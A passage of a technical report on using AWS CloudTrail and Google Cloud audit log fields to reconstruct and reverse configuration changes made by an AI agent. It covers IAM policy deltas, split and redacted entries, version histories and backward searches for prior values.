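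Changes inside a virtual machine leave the least evidence in CloudTrail. When somebody logs in through AWS's EC2 Instance Connect service, CloudTrail records the machine's identifier, the login name and a public key. It doesn't record the commands that follow, because they aren't AWS API calls.

### Common write calls

The following verdicts assume that the call succeeded and nobody has changed the resource since. "Request" means the request parameters are enough to write the inverse call, and "Request and response" means the operator also needs values from responseElements. The RDS verdicts are inferences from AWS's general rules for these fields and from how the calls behave.

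| Service | Logged call | Inverse call | Sufficient information | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC2 | RunInstances | TerminateInstances | Request and response | AWS assigns the machine's identifier |
| EC2 | StopInstances | StartInstances | Request and response | The response shows which machines were running |
| EC2 | AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress | RevokeSecurityGroupIngress | Request | AWS rejects duplicate rules, so the rule was new |
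| EC2 | RevokeSecurityGroupIngress, by rule identifier | AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress | Request and response, if the log includes the removed rule | The request has only the identifier |
| EC2 | TerminateInstances | None | Not enough | The machine's settings and contents are missing |
| IAM | CreateUser | DeleteUser | Request | The caller chooses the name |
| IAM | AttachRolePolicy | DetachRolePolicy | Not enough | The role may already have had the policy |
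| IAM | UpdateAssumeRolePolicy | The same call with the old document | Not enough | The old document is missing |
| S3 | CreateBucket | DeleteBucket | Request, except in North Virginia | A repeated creation can succeed in North Virginia |
| S3 | DeleteBucket | CreateBucket, for an empty replacement | Not enough | The entry has only the bucket's name |
| RDS | CreateDBInstance | DeleteDBInstance | Request | The caller chooses the name |
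| RDS | StartDBInstance | StopDBInstance | Request | The call fails if the database is already running |
| Lambda | CreateFunction | DeleteFunction | Request | The caller chooses the name |
| Lambda | DeleteFunction | CreateFunction | Not enough | The code and settings are missing |

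## What Google Cloud audit entries record and which inverse calls they yield

Google's audit entries have a field for a resource's prior state, which CloudTrail's general record lacks. An operator could reverse most overwriting calls from the log if every Google service filled this field, but there is little public evidence that services do. When a call changes who has access to a resource, the entry can also list exactly which permissions the call added and removed. This source of old values is better documented but covers only access changes.

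### The AuditLog payload

A Google Cloud audit entry has an outer record, which holds the time and resource type, and a protoPayload field, which describes the call. Google Cloud's *AuditLog* defines 17 fields for this payload, and an operator writing an inverse call mainly needs eight of them.

| Field | Contents | Use in an inverse call |
|---|---|---|
| serviceName | The API that received the call | Which API to call |
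| methodName | The action | Which method reverses it |
| resourceName | The path of the target | What to act on |
| request | The parameters the caller sent | New values |
| response | The values the service returned | Server-assigned values |
| metadata | Details specific to the service | Sometimes a list of changes |
| status | An error code and message | Filtering out failed calls |
| resourceOriginalState | The state before the change | Old values |

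Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service, puts the API version in front of its method names. According to Google Cloud's *Migrating from activity logs to audit logs*, the same deletion can appear as v1.compute.instances.delete or beta.compute.instances.delete. A program that looks up inverse calls has to drop this prefix, much as it has to drop the dates from Lambda's action names.

The resource name is usually a full path, such as projects/my-project/zones/us-east1-b/instances/my-instance-name, so the operator doesn't need to look elsewhere for the project or zone. For some calls it is only the path of a collection, such as all the instances in a zone, and the operator has to find the resource's name in the request or response. For virtual machines, the outer record also includes an instance ID, which the operator can compare with the live machine's ID, as with IAM's user IDs on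 AWS.

A successful call has an empty status, but it may not have changed anything. Some Google APIs accept a parameter called validateOnly, which makes the service check a request without carrying it out. Google Cloud's *Change log for GCP_CLOUDAUDIT*, which lists changes to the program that reads audit entries for Google's security product, confirms that this parameter can appear in logged requests. An EC2 dry run always returns an error, but a validateOnly request that passes may look like a real change. A cleanup program should therefore check for the parameter before inverting the call.

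### The field for prior state

Google defines resourceOriginalState as the resource's state before the change. The field is present only if the call successfully modified the resource. Google says it should generally contain all the changed fields except those already in the request, the response or the service-specific data. Suppose an agent changes a virtual machine's type from e2-standard-4 to e2-small. If the entry contained the old type, the operator could stop the machine and restore that type with setMachineType.

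Google's definition of resourceOriginalState leaves out changed fields that are already included elsewhere in the entry, such as in the request. A request to change the machine type includes that field, but with its new value, so an engineer who read the definition literally could omit the field from resourceOriginalState and lose the old value. Google presumably means to leave out only old values that appear elsewhere in the entry, but the wording is ambiguous.

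Google's reference doesn't list which services fill the resourceOriginalState field, and published entries are only weak evidence. Google's sample entry for an IAM policy change lacks the field, but Google shortened that sample. The security company Sekoia.io includes raw samples in its guide *Google Cloud Audit Logs*. The one for a user switching off two-step verification also lacks the field, but its method name already reveals the earlier setting. Between June 2024 and April 2026, Google changed how its security product reads more than a hundred fields of these entries, and resourceOriginalState wasn't among them. Google may have handled it earlier, or its security customers may not need it.

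An operator can find out more from their own logs with one search:

```
protoPayload.resourceOriginalState:*
```

This returns every entry that contains the field. An empty result doesn't prove that no service fills the field, because the account may not use the services that do. Anyone planning to rely on the field for a particular method should first use that method to change a throwaway resource and read the resulting entry.

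Google's wording is firmer for location changes. A separate field, resourceLocation, has two lists, one of locations before the call and one of locations after it, and Google says that requests that change a resource's location "must" fill both. Moving a storage bucket to another region is such a change, so its entry should show the operator which region to move it back to.

### Reversing a change to an IAM policy

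Google Cloud grants access through allow policies. A policy is a list of bindings, each of which gives a role to one or more members, such as users and service accounts (identities for programs). According to Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies*, a caller changes a policy by reading it, editing it and writing the whole policy back. The write method, SetIamPolicy, therefore overwrites the existing policy, and its request contains the entire new policy but not the old one.

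The entry can make up for this with a field called policyDelta. Google Cloud's *Class AuditData (1.8.0)* defines it as the difference between the original policy and the new one. Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* includes a sample entry from 2019 in which somebody gives a user access to private logs. Its relevant parts are:

```
methodName    SetIamPolicy
request       resource: my-gcp-project-id
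serviceData   policyDelta, bindingDeltas:
                action: ADD
                role: roles/logging.privateLogViewer
                member: user:user@example.com
```

To invert the delta, the operator removes each binding marked ADD and adds each one marked REMOVE. With Google's command-line tool, the inverse of the sample is:

```
gcloud projects remove-iam-policy-binding my-gcp-project-id \
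    --role=roles/logging.privateLogViewer \
    --member=user:user@example.com
```

In general, if A is the set of role and member pairs that the call added, and R is the set it removed, then

old policy = (new policy − A) ∪ R

The operator can apply the same formula to the live policy even if an engineer has since granted other people access, because it removes only what the agent added and restores only what the agent deleted.

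The delta can also show when a call succeeded without changing anything, which AWS's entries for AttachRolePolicy don't show. If an agent grants a role that the member already has, that grant is in both the original and new policies, so the delta shouldn't include it.

The policy delta in an audit entry should reveal changes that the agent made by accident. Suppose an agent reads a policy, an engineer adds Maria to it, and the agent then writes back its edited copy, which doesn't include Maria. The agent's request looks normal, but the delta should include a REMOVE for Maria, and inverting that would restore her access.

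Google's protection against such accidents is the etag, a value in each policy that changes when the policy does. An operator should use it when writing the inverse:

1. Read the live policy and its etag with getIamPolicy.
2. Remove the pairs in A and add the pairs in R.
3. Send the edited policy and the same etag with SetIamPolicy.

If somebody changes the policy after the operator reads it, the etag no longer matches, so the write fails and the operator can start again. Google Cloud strongly recommends sending the etag and requires it for policies that use IAM Conditions, which restrict when a binding applies. The etag only detects changes made between the operator's read and write, not edits made between the agent's call and that read.

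A delta can include a condition as well as a role and a member, according to documentation from Tessl, which supplies library guides to coding agents. The inverse has to include the same condition, because a member can have the same role under several conditions. The operator should also check that a service account in the delta is still the same account, since someone may have deleted it and created another with the same address.

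### Deltas that go missing

In the sample, the delta is in serviceData, a field that Google has deprecated in favour of metadata. A program written from the current reference might look only in metadata and miss the delta. Google still lists App Engine, BigQuery, IAM and Cloud Storage as using the old field, and it added Cloud Storage to that list in early 2026.

Exporting the log can also remove the delta. For *Mind the Gap*, researchers at the security company Permiso switched off audit logging for every service in a Google Cloud organisation, which is also a SetIamPolicy call. Google's log viewer, Logs Explorer, showed the full delta, including the service and the types of log. The copy exported to an outside analytics platform had the same identifier and timestamp, but its delta was empty. The delta for a change to a role binding was exported intact. Permiso found no documented rule for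 which deltas are kept in exports.

An empty delta in an exported log can mean either that the call changed nothing or that the export dropped the changes. It's safer to look up the entry in Logs Explorer, where Permiso found the delta complete. The case that Permiso tested is also important to reverse quickly, because the Data Access log won't include calls that an agent makes while that logging is off.

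### Matching the two entries for a long operation

Some API calls return before the work is finished. Creating a virtual machine is an example. For these calls, Google writes one entry when the operation starts and another when it completes. The following invented example uses Google's field names:

```
Start entry
operation      id: operation-1234, first: true
methodName     v1.compute.instances.insert
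resourceName   projects/my-project/zones/us-east1-b/instances/web-1
request        name: web-1, machineType, disks, networkInterfaces

Completion entry
operation      id: operation-1234, last: true
methodName     v1.compute.instances.insert
resourceName   projects/my-project/zones/us-east1-b/instances/web-1
```

The inverse is:

```
gcloud compute instances delete web-1 \
    --project=my-project --zone=us-east1-b
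```

The start entry for a Compute Engine operation tends to contain the request and response, while the completion entry has neither. But the start entry can't show whether the operation succeeded, so a program that relies on it alone might try to reverse changes that never happened. An undo program therefore has to match the two entries by operation.id and operation.producer, take the request parameters from the start entry, and check the status in the completion entry.

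Mishandling the start and completion entries for a creation often does little harm, since both have the resource name and a second attempt to delete the machine would normally fail. The request matters more if the agent later deletes a machine that an engineer created, because the engineer's start entry may have the disk and network settings for a replacement, while the completion entry probably won't.

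If an operation finishes immediately or fails, Google writes a single entry marked as both first and last instead of a pair, so the operator needs the status to tell which happened. Some services omit the operation field when an operation fails, so a failed long operation looks like an ordinary call until the operator checks the status.

Two similar entries can record separate actions rather than one long operation. If Data Access logging is on, copying a file in Cloud Storage, Google's file storage service, produces one entry for reading the original and another for writing the copy. Undoing the copy requires inverting only the write.

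### What a partial update reveals

Many Google APIs have a patch method, which changes only the fields in the request. Suppose an agent calls firewalls.patch to set a firewall rule's priority to 900. The operator can tell from the logged request that only the priority can have changed, and can look up the rule's other fields in the live account. But the request doesn't include the old priority, so the operator has to find that somewhere else before writing the inverse call.

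A patch request is more helpful than a full replacement. If the agent had called firewalls.update, the request would have contained the entire new rule, and any of its fields might have changed. In planning terms, a patch has fewer overwritten variables and more environment variables, so the operator has fewer old values to search for.

The advantage is smaller for fields that contain lists, because Compute Engine's patch methods replace the whole list. If a patch sets a rule's permitted source addresses to one range, the request looks the same whether the agent added that range to an empty list or removed five others. Guessing which change occurred is risky because removing the five ranges may have cut off five offices.

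For some methods, Google adds a description of the change to the audit entry's metadata field. Virtual machines also have their own store of settings called metadata, which can include startup scripts and login keys. Google's parser change log mentions a field, instanceMetadataDelta.addedMetadataKeys, that lists the names of new settings. An operator can use these names to remove settings the agent added, but would also need the old value to restore a setting the agent replaced.

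As with CloudTrail, a program may need to rename logged fields before sending them. For example, a firewall rule's list of blocked protocols is named "denieds" in the log but "denied" in the Compute Engine API.

### Cloud Storage entries

By default, Cloud Storage entries contain less detail than an ordinary patch entry. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, the request and response include details specific to Cloud Storage only if the customer has turned on detailed audit logging mode. Without it, an operator may see that an agent updated a bucket's settings but not which ones.

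With the mode on, the log includes the parameters in the address and body of each request. Google Cloud warns that this information isn't guaranteed and that entries may occasionally be empty. Turning the mode on after an incident doesn't add details to existing entries.

The missing details matter most when a setting causes later damage. For example, an agent could add a lifecycle rule that makes Cloud Storage delete files older than a week. Google's audit logs record the update to the bucket but not the deletions the rule then causes. An operator who finds the rule in the live bucket can remove it to stop further deletions, but the log won't show which files are already gone.

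Changes to a bucket's IAM policy are easier to reverse. Cloud Storage is one of the services that put IAM data in serviceData, so the entry can list the added and removed bindings even when the request lacks detail.

### The callerAgent field

Before inverting any calls, an operator has to work out which ones the agent made. As of October 2026, Google's AuditLog reference includes a callerAgent field, described as "Information set when the caller is an agent." But Google documents the field's type as having no fields of its own, so an entry can contain at most an empty object there.

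If Google included the empty callerAgent object only for agents, an operator could find all their calls by searching for entries that contain it. The object has no fields for a name or session, so it wouldn't distinguish two agents working in the same project or two tasks by one agent. It also doesn't record the state before the call.

Google doesn't explain in the reference how it decides that a caller is an agent. An agent that runs the ordinary command-line tool with an engineer's credentials may look just like the engineer. The field also seems to be new, since another version of the reference, Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit*, doesn't list it.

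For now, giving each agent its own service account is more reliable. The account's address then normally appears in authenticationInfo as the caller, so an operator can filter on it. The entry also includes the name of the program that made the call, but the caller supplies that name and Google doesn't verify it.

In Cloud Storage, a caller can attach up to four labels to a request by adding headers that begin with x-goog-custom-audit, and Google copies them into the audit entry's metadata. A company could have its agent's software add a session number to every call. Each label can hold up to 1,200 characters, so the software could also read a small setting before changing it and record the old value in a label. The entry would then contain the information needed for the inverse call, but only if the company had set this up before the agent started.

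### Common write methods

The verdicts below assume that the call succeeded, nobody has changed the resource since, and resourceOriginalState is missing. "Sufficient alone" means that the resource name and request are enough. "Sufficient with other fields" means that the operator also needs the service-specific data in serviceData or metadata. Most verdicts are inferences from how the methods work and from Google's general rules for these fields, because Google publishes few complete entries.

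| Service | Logged method | Inverse call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Engine | instances.insert | instances.delete | Sufficient alone | The caller chooses the name |
| Compute Engine | instances.setMachineType | The same method with the old type | Insufficient | The request has only the new type |
| Compute Engine | instances.setMetadata | The same method without the added settings | Sufficient with other fields, for additions only | The entry can list the names of added settings |
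| Compute Engine | instances.delete | None | Insufficient | The machine's settings and contents are missing |
| Compute Engine | firewalls.insert | firewalls.delete | Sufficient alone | The caller chooses the name |
| Compute Engine | firewalls.patch | The same method with the old values | Insufficient | The request shows which fields to restore, but not their old values |
| IAM policies | SetIamPolicy | The same method with the delta reversed | Sufficient with other fields | The delta lists added and removed bindings |
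| Cloud Storage | buckets.create | buckets.delete | Sufficient alone | Google rejects a name that is already taken |
| Cloud Storage | buckets.update | The same method with the old settings | Insufficient | By default, even the new settings may be missing |

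## Overwriting calls and the search for the previous value

An S3 bucket policy is a document that determines who can use a bucket and its files. PutBucketPolicy replaces the whole document, and AWS labels the call in its sample code "overwrite an existing policy". According to AWS's *PutBucketPolicy*, the request contains the new policy and a successful response has an empty body, so the old policy appears in neither.

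AWS doesn't seem to have published a full audit entry for this call, but AWS's *PutKeyPolicy* includes a 2022 entry for a similar call that replaces an encryption key's policy. That entry contains the complete new policy and a null response.

The old policy may still be in the log entry for the call that set it. AWS's *Retrieving previous versions of S3 bucket policies* explains how to find it by hand. The operator opens the event history for the bucket's Region, searches for PutBucketPolicy, picks the entry from before the unwanted change and copies the policy from its request parameters. This is free and needs no preparation because CloudTrail logs bucket-level calls by default, as AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* confirms.

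### Searching the log backwards

The same search works for other overwritten settings, with some extra steps:

```
previous_value(resource, field, first_agent_write):
    writes = successful calls before first_agent_write that
             could have changed this field of this resource
    sort writes by time, newest first
    partial = empty list
    for each w in writes:
        if the log lacks the value that w set:
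            return UNKNOWN
        if w changed only part of the field:
            add w to partial
        else:
            value = the whole value that w set
            apply the partial changes to value, oldest first
            return value
    return UNKNOWN
```

Several kinds of call can change a bucket's policy. DeleteBucketPolicy removes it, and CreateBucket produces a bucket without one. AWS's instructions cover only PutBucketPolicy, so an operator who follows them could bring back a policy that an engineer had deliberately deleted. It's safer to list every entry for the bucket, for which AWS gives a command:

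```
aws cloudtrail lookup-events --region us-east-1 \
    --lookup-attributes \
    AttributeKey=ResourceName,AttributeValue=example-reports
```

The following invented entries show a search that succeeds:

```
2026-09-14 10:02:31  PutBucketPolicy  engineer  policy A
2026-10-05 16:20:44  PutBucketPolicy  engineer  policy B (AccessDenied)
2026-11-20 15:40:12  PutBucketPolicy  agent     policy C
2026-11-20 15:47:50  PutBucketPolicy  agent     policy D
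```

On 21 November an operator decides to undo the agent's work. The search starts from the agent's first write, at 15:40, because starting from the second would return the agent's own policy C. It skips policy B, which never took effect, and returns policy A. The operator saves that document to a file and sends it back:

```
aws s3api put-bucket-policy --bucket example-reports \
    --policy file://policy-a.json
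```

Bucket policies have no partial updates, so the search can stop at the first successful write it finds. For settings that do have them, the search may have to go further back. Suppose an engineer creates a Google Cloud firewall rule in September and patches its list of source addresses in October, and in November an agent replaces the whole rule. Recovering the previous rule requires taking the full rule from the September entry and applying the October patch to it.

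### When the search finds nothing

The entry for policy A was 68 days old when the operator looked for it. If the engineer had set the policy in July, the entry would have dropped out of the 90-day event history, and only an existing trail would still have it. Entries for old, stable settings are the most likely to be missing, and other programs often depend on those settings.

An empty result is also ambiguous. The bucket may never have had a policy, in which case the inverse call is to delete the agent's policy. But it may have had one that somebody set before the log begins, and then deleting the agent's policy could leave the bucket's users without access. If the log includes the bucket's creation, an empty result means there was no earlier policy, since a new bucket has none.

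Many other settings start with a default that no caller ever sends. For example, S3 can keep old versions of files, but AWS's *How S3 Versioning works* says this feature is off in a new bucket. If an agent turns it on, the log may contain no earlier request with the old value, and the operator then has to get that value from AWS's documentation.

Documented defaults change too. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), S3 began on 6 April 2026 to block SSE-C, encryption with a key the caller supplies, in new buckets. Identical requests to create a bucket in March and in May could therefore have produced different settings. An operator needs the default that applied on the day the bucket was created.

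Sometimes the log has an entry for the earlier call but not the value it set. CloudTrail omits request parameters larger than 100 KB, though this shouldn't affect bucket policies, which S3 limits to 20 KB. If the value is missing, the search has to stop at that entry, because the earlier call had already replaced any older value before the agent acted.

### When the search finds the wrong value

If AWS changed a setting itself, the search can return a plausible value that is out of date. This is more dangerous than finding nothing, which at least alerts the operator to a problem. According to AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*, when S3 introduced the new default for SSE-C, it also blocked SSE-C in existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted that way. Customers didn't request this change, so the encryption settings logged when an engineer set them in March would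 be an unreliable guide to the bucket's state in May.

Bucket policies can change without a request as well. In this second invented example, policy A lets a user called maria read the bucket's files:

```
2026-09-14 10:02:31  PutBucketPolicy  engineer  policy A
2026-10-08 09:11:05  DeleteUser       admin     maria
2026-10-19 13:30:22  CreateUser       admin     maria
2026-11-20 15:40:12  PutBucketPolicy  agent     policy C
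```

The search again returns policy A, but policy A was no longer in force when the agent replaced it. A bucket policy refers to a user by a full identifier that includes the user's name. AWS's *Unable to access the S3 bucket after the IAM user was recreated* explains that after somebody deletes the user, the old user's unique ID replaces that identifier in the policy. So from 8 October the live policy referred to a deleted user, and the new maria had no access. If the operator sends policy A, S3 will match the name to the new maria and give her access.

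Whether this does any harm depends on who the new maria is. In the case AWS describes, the customer expected the recreated user to have access, and AWS advised putting her identifier back in the policy. But the new maria could also be a different employee with the same name. The operator wouldn't learn of either possibility from a list of the bucket's own entries, because the two middle entries are about a user.

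If nobody had recreated maria, S3 would have refused policy A. AWS's *Why do I get the error "Invalid principal in policy"* lists deleted users and roles among the causes of that error. The operator would have to remove her from the policy before S3 accepted it, and so would at least notice the problem.

Late or badly ordered entries can also produce a wrong value. If two engineers replace a policy within the same second, the timestamps may not show whose version came last. AWS warns that a log file can contain entries from any time before its delivery, so it isn't enough to read only the files from around the incident. If CloudTrail is slow to deliver the entry for an engineer's change on 10 November, a search on 21 November could still return the policy from September. Comparing the result with what the bucket's users remember is an easy but crude check.

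### Versions that AWS keeps

For some resources, AWS stores the old value, and the inverse call only has to point to it or copy it back.

| Resource | What AWS keeps | Inverse call | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM managed policy | Up to five versions | SetDefaultPolicyVersion | Somebody may have deleted the old version |
| EC2 launch template | Each version until somebody deletes it | ModifyLaunchTemplate | Somebody may have deleted the old version |
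| Lambda function | Published versions | UpdateFunctionCode, with the published code | Code that nobody published |
| S3 object | Each version, if versioning is on | CopyObject, from the old version | Versioning is off by default |
| IAM inline policy | Nothing | PutRolePolicy, for a role, with the old document | The old document |
| S3 bucket policy | Nothing | PutBucketPolicy, with the old document | The old document |

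Customers can write two kinds of IAM policy. A managed policy stands alone and can apply to many users and roles, while an inline policy is part of a single user, group or role. AWS's *Versioning IAM policies* says that editing a managed policy creates a new version and leaves the old one in place, but that inline policies have no versions. If an agent overwrites an inline policy, the operator still has to search the log for the previous policy.

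To restore a managed policy, the operator makes the old version the default, which is the version in force. AWS's *SetDefaultPolicyVersion* takes only the policy's identifier and the version's, such as v1, but choosing the right version is harder. Suppose v1 works, an engineer introduces an error in v2 and goes back to v1, and an agent then creates v3 and makes it the default. AWS has sample code that sorts the versions by date and restores the one before the current default, which here would be the broken v2. The log is a better guide because the last successful call to set the default before the agent's call specifies v1.

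The five-version limit matters if an agent edits the same policy repeatedly. If the policy starts with only v1, the agent's first four edits bring the total to five. The agent then has to delete a version before it can make a fifth edit through the API, and it may delete v1. IAM won't delete the default version, but v1 lost that protection once the agent made another version the default.

Launch templates, which hold settings for starting virtual machines, are similar. AWS's *Modify a launch template (manage launch template versions)* says that users can't edit a template in place, but can add versions and choose the default. A request for a new version can name an existing version as its base and list only the changes, such as a different disk image. The audit entry would then contain just the new image, but the operator can look up the full settings of both versions in the live account.

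Lambda's protection is weaker because it depends on somebody having published a version. AWS's *Manage Lambda function versions* explains that each deployment overwrites the function's working copy, called $LATEST, while publishing saves an immutable snapshot of the code and most settings. Suppose an engineer publishes version 7, then deploys a fix without publishing it. If an agent then overwrites $LATEST, restoring version 7 will undo the agent's change but also lose the fix. Before treating the last published version as the prior state, an operator should check the log for deployments between its publication and the agent's change.

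With versioning on, overwriting a file in S3 adds a new version, and an ordinary deletion only adds a marker that hides the file. According to AWS's *Restoring previous versions*, the operator can reverse an overwrite by either copying the old version back on top or permanently deleting the new one. Copying is safer because it keeps the agent's version in case the operator has made a mistake. Changing a file's tags doesn't create a version, so the old tags are lost.

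File versions also make up for the missing file-level entries in the default log. AWS's *Undoing Changes in S3 Files* describes an open-source tool that uses an inventory of the bucket rather than the log. The operator specifies a time and, optionally, a folder, and the tool identifies which files to restore or hide. AWS says it can reverse ten million changes in under an hour. A full rollback reverses everyone's changes since that time, not just the agent's. It also requires the old versions, and many buckets have a rule that deletes them after a set number of days. AWS recommends suspending such rules before starting a recovery.

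S3 doesn't keep old versions of bucket policies, even in a bucket that keeps every version of its files. In a post on retrieving old policies, AWS suggests building a Lambda function that copies each new policy into a database when its log entry appears. AWS Config, a service that records the history of resources' settings, is another source of old values if the customer turned it on before the change.

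### Changes recorded with their old values

Changes are much simpler to reverse when a system records each one together with the value it replaced. DynamoDB, an AWS database service, can do this for the items in a table. If the customer has turned on point-in-time recovery, DynamoDB tracks changes for up to 35 days and can export the changes from a chosen period. The export can include each changed item as it was at the start and end of the period.

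AWS's *Recover from accidental DynamoDB changes using Bulk Executor* introduces a command, revert-export, that reads such an export and writes the old items back. The command reuses an existing one for loading exports and adds a step that replaces each new item with the old one. In AWS's example, a faulty migration runs for two hours. The operator exports that window and runs revert-export, which deletes the items the migration added, restores those it deleted and resets those it modified.

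The export has each item's value from before the migration first changed it, so the operator doesn't have to search for earlier writes, sort them or choose an inverse for each call, even if an item changed many times. Google's resourceOriginalState field could make configuration changes almost as easy to reverse if services filled it in, and Google's IAM deltas already make access changes almost as easy to reverse.

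The operator must still decide which changes to undo. AWS warns that valid writes usually happen alongside the mistaken ones, and that reverting the whole export would lose the valid ones. The operator can supply a short Python function to sort the changes. One of AWS's examples restores only deleted customers from California, and another divides orders into those to keep, those to undo and those to correct. Both select items by their contents, not by who changed them, so an operator cleaning up after an agent would need a way to recognise the agent's writes, such as a list of the orders it was working on.

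## Omitted, redacted and oversized parameters

Searching the log for an old value only works if the earlier entry contains it. Both providers leave out some values because they are too large or may be private. The providers remove these values before anyone can read the entry, so an operator can't recover them by asking for more permissions.

### Values that are too large

CloudTrail applies its 100 KB limit separately to requestParameters and responseElements, and drops the whole content of a field that exceeds it instead of shortening the field. An oversized request leaves a marker with the reason "requestParameters too large", according to Elastic's *AWS CloudTrail Log Evasion* (2025).

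Few configuration requests are that large, but some responses could be. If an agent starts several hundred virtual machines with one call, EC2 returns a description of each, and the log could omit all their identifiers. The operator would then have to find the machines in the live account, for instance by their launch times.

CloudTrail also limits the whole entry to 256 KB, which customers can't raise (AWS, *Quotas in Amazon CloudTrail*). The exception is CloudTrail Lake, where customers have been able to choose a maximum of 1 MB since May 2025 (AWS, *CloudTrail Lake now supports event enrichment and expanded event size*, 2025). With this setting, CloudTrail drops a field only if the entry exceeds 1 MB and the field exceeds its own limit. A 150 KB request would therefore normally be kept in Lake but be missing from the 90-day event history.

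When an entry exceeds 1 MB, CloudTrail cuts fields in this order:

```
annotation, requestID, additionalEventData, serviceEventDetails,
userAgent, errorCode, eventContext, responseElements,
requestParameters, errorMessage
```

CloudTrail cuts the response before the request, so identifiers that AWS assigned are more likely to be lost than values the caller sent. Although errorCode comes early in the order, it is unlikely to be cut, because CloudTrail cuts that field only if it is longer than 1 KB and error codes are short. Without its error code, a failed call could be mistaken for a successful one.

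The larger limit covers only Lake's event data stores, the collections where it keeps entries. It doesn't cover the event history, trails, or copies sent to the AWS services CloudWatch Logs and EventBridge. Lake is closed to new customers, so most operators can't get the larger limit. AWS recommends that existing customers move their Lake data to CloudWatch and try a small sample first. That sample should include their largest entries, because CloudTrail doesn't send entries over 256 KB to CloudWatch Logs.

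Google's approach is better for reversal because it splits an oversized audit entry into several entries instead of dropping fields. The limit is 512 KiB per entry, according to Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits*. According to Google Cloud's *Split audit log entries*, the pieces share a `split.uid`, and each has its position (`split.index`) and the total number of pieces (`split.totalSplits`). To rebuild the original entry, a program has to collect all the pieces, sort them by position and join the request, response and metadata fields.

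Reading only one piece can be worse than reading none, because Google may cut a value in the middle. Suppose an oversized request contains a long list of users:

```
split.index 0   user:ann@example.com, user:raj@example.co
split.index 1   (empty),              m
```

The empty item keeps the positions aligned, so "m" joins the second address. A program that used only the first piece would find raj@example.co, a valid address at a different domain, and might give a stranger access. The method and resource names appear in every piece, so a program that treated each piece as a separate call would try to reverse the same call several times.

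### Values that AWS removes as sensitive

AWS's *Redact sensitive data from CloudTrail logs* describes three ways to keep secrets out of log entries. Developers can strip fields in their own code or label them as sensitive so that CloudTrail removes them automatically. CloudTrail can also remove fields whose names contain words such as "password", though AWS warns developers not to rely on this alone. The two automatic methods check a field's label or name rather than its content, so they can also remove harmless values.

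This may be what happened to a customer who posted *Show sensitive data in cloudwatch cloudtrail logs* on AWS's support forum. EC2 has on/off settings that protect a virtual machine from being stopped or terminated. The customer wanted to track ModifyInstanceAttribute calls that changed this protection, but the log showed "sensitiveDataRemoved" instead of the value. The accepted answer, from AWS, was that EC2 keeps sensitive information in user data out of CloudTrail, although the customer had asked about a protection setting. User data is text or a script that a customer passes to a virtual machine, and it sometimes contains passwords.

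A caller of AWS's *ModifyInstanceAttribute* can change termination protection through a dedicated parameter, DisableApiTermination, or through a general one, Value, which also accepts user data. EC2 probably removes the content of Value from the log whatever the caller is changing. If so, the log contains the new setting only when the caller used DisableApiTermination.

AWS suggested monitoring activity inside the machine or comparing saved copies of its user data. Neither workaround would have helped much, because EC2 stores the protection setting outside the machine. Another reply suggested checking permissions and masking rules, but the customer already had administrator rights and no masking rules. Changing either couldn't have revealed the value anyway, because EC2 never sent it to the log.

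Termination protection is off by default, according to AWS's *Change instance termination protection*, and an operator can check its current value on the live machine. That value doesn't show whether the agent's call changed anything, so the operator may not know which setting to restore. Turning protection on is usually safer, because at worst a program that needs to terminate the machine will fail until somebody turns protection off again.

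Missing user data is a bigger problem. Securosis' *Explore the Power and Pain of User-Data* describes a virtual machine launched with a made-up username and password in its user data. The RunInstances entry in CloudTrail didn't include them, though anyone with permission to read EC2 settings could see them in the console until the machine was terminated. If an agent terminates a machine that was set up by a script in its user data, neither the log nor the live account has the script.

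Lambda leaves out values without a marker. In its Lambda guide, AWS lists the parameters that CloudTrail omits:

| Logged call | Omitted |
|---|---|
| CreateFunction | Uploaded code and environment variables |
| UpdateFunctionCode | Uploaded code |
| UpdateFunctionConfiguration | Environment variables |
| PublishLayerVersion | Uploaded code for a layer, a package that functions can share |

Environment variables are settings that a function reads when it runs, such as a database address or password. CloudTrail omits them from every entry, so searching older entries doesn't help. The function's code is sometimes easier to find. CloudTrail omits the ZipFile parameter, which contains code sent in the request itself, but a caller can instead give the location of a file in S3. AWS doesn't list that location as omitted, so an operator may be able to find it in the log and fetch the file, if it's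 still there.

### Why full logging would be worse

Logging every secret would make changes easier to reverse, but far more people could then read those secrets. Securosis points out that companies use these logs for operations as well as security. Many also copy the logs to other systems. An AI agent with permission to read the logs could read the passwords too.

Logged secrets would also be hard to remove. Nobody can edit CloudTrail's event history, and Google keeps Admin Activity entries for a fixed 400 days. Lambda encrypts environment variables and uploaded code, and customers can use their own key for both. A copy of either in the log would bypass the controls on that key.

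When somebody enters a wrong user name while signing in to AWS, CloudTrail replaces it with HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS, according to AWS's *Why did GuardDuty report the finding HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS?*. The security company Panther quotes AWS's explanation that people accidentally type passwords into that field. This redaction doesn't hinder an operator who is undoing changes, because a failed sign-in needs no inverse call.

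A log can sometimes help identify a secret without revealing it. In AWS's sample entry for CreateKeyPair, a redaction marker replaces the private key, but the response still contains a fingerprint, a short value computed from the key. An operator can check whether a key is the right one by comparing its fingerprint with the one in the log. Logging a weak password's fingerprint wouldn't be safe, because an attacker could compute fingerprints for common passwords until one matched.

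### What Google leaves out

Google Cloud says that the request and response fields in its audit log entries may omit values that are too large, privacy-sensitive or duplicated elsewhere in the entry, and should never include user-generated data, such as file contents. This rule is broader than Lambda's list because it applies to all services, but it is also vaguer because Google doesn't list which parameters each service omits or define a marker for missing ones.

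Parameters omitted because they duplicate other fields cause the least trouble, since the operator can look for their values elsewhere in the entry. For example, the resource's name may be in resourceName instead of the request. Google also sometimes removes the caller's email address for privacy, which can make the agent's calls harder to find.

Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), which runs applications packaged in containers, generally logs the full request and response for calls that create, update or delete something, according to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*. This is unusually helpful for reversal. If an agent overwrites a Deployment, which describes how to run an application, the operator can look for the earlier version in the log entry for the previous write.

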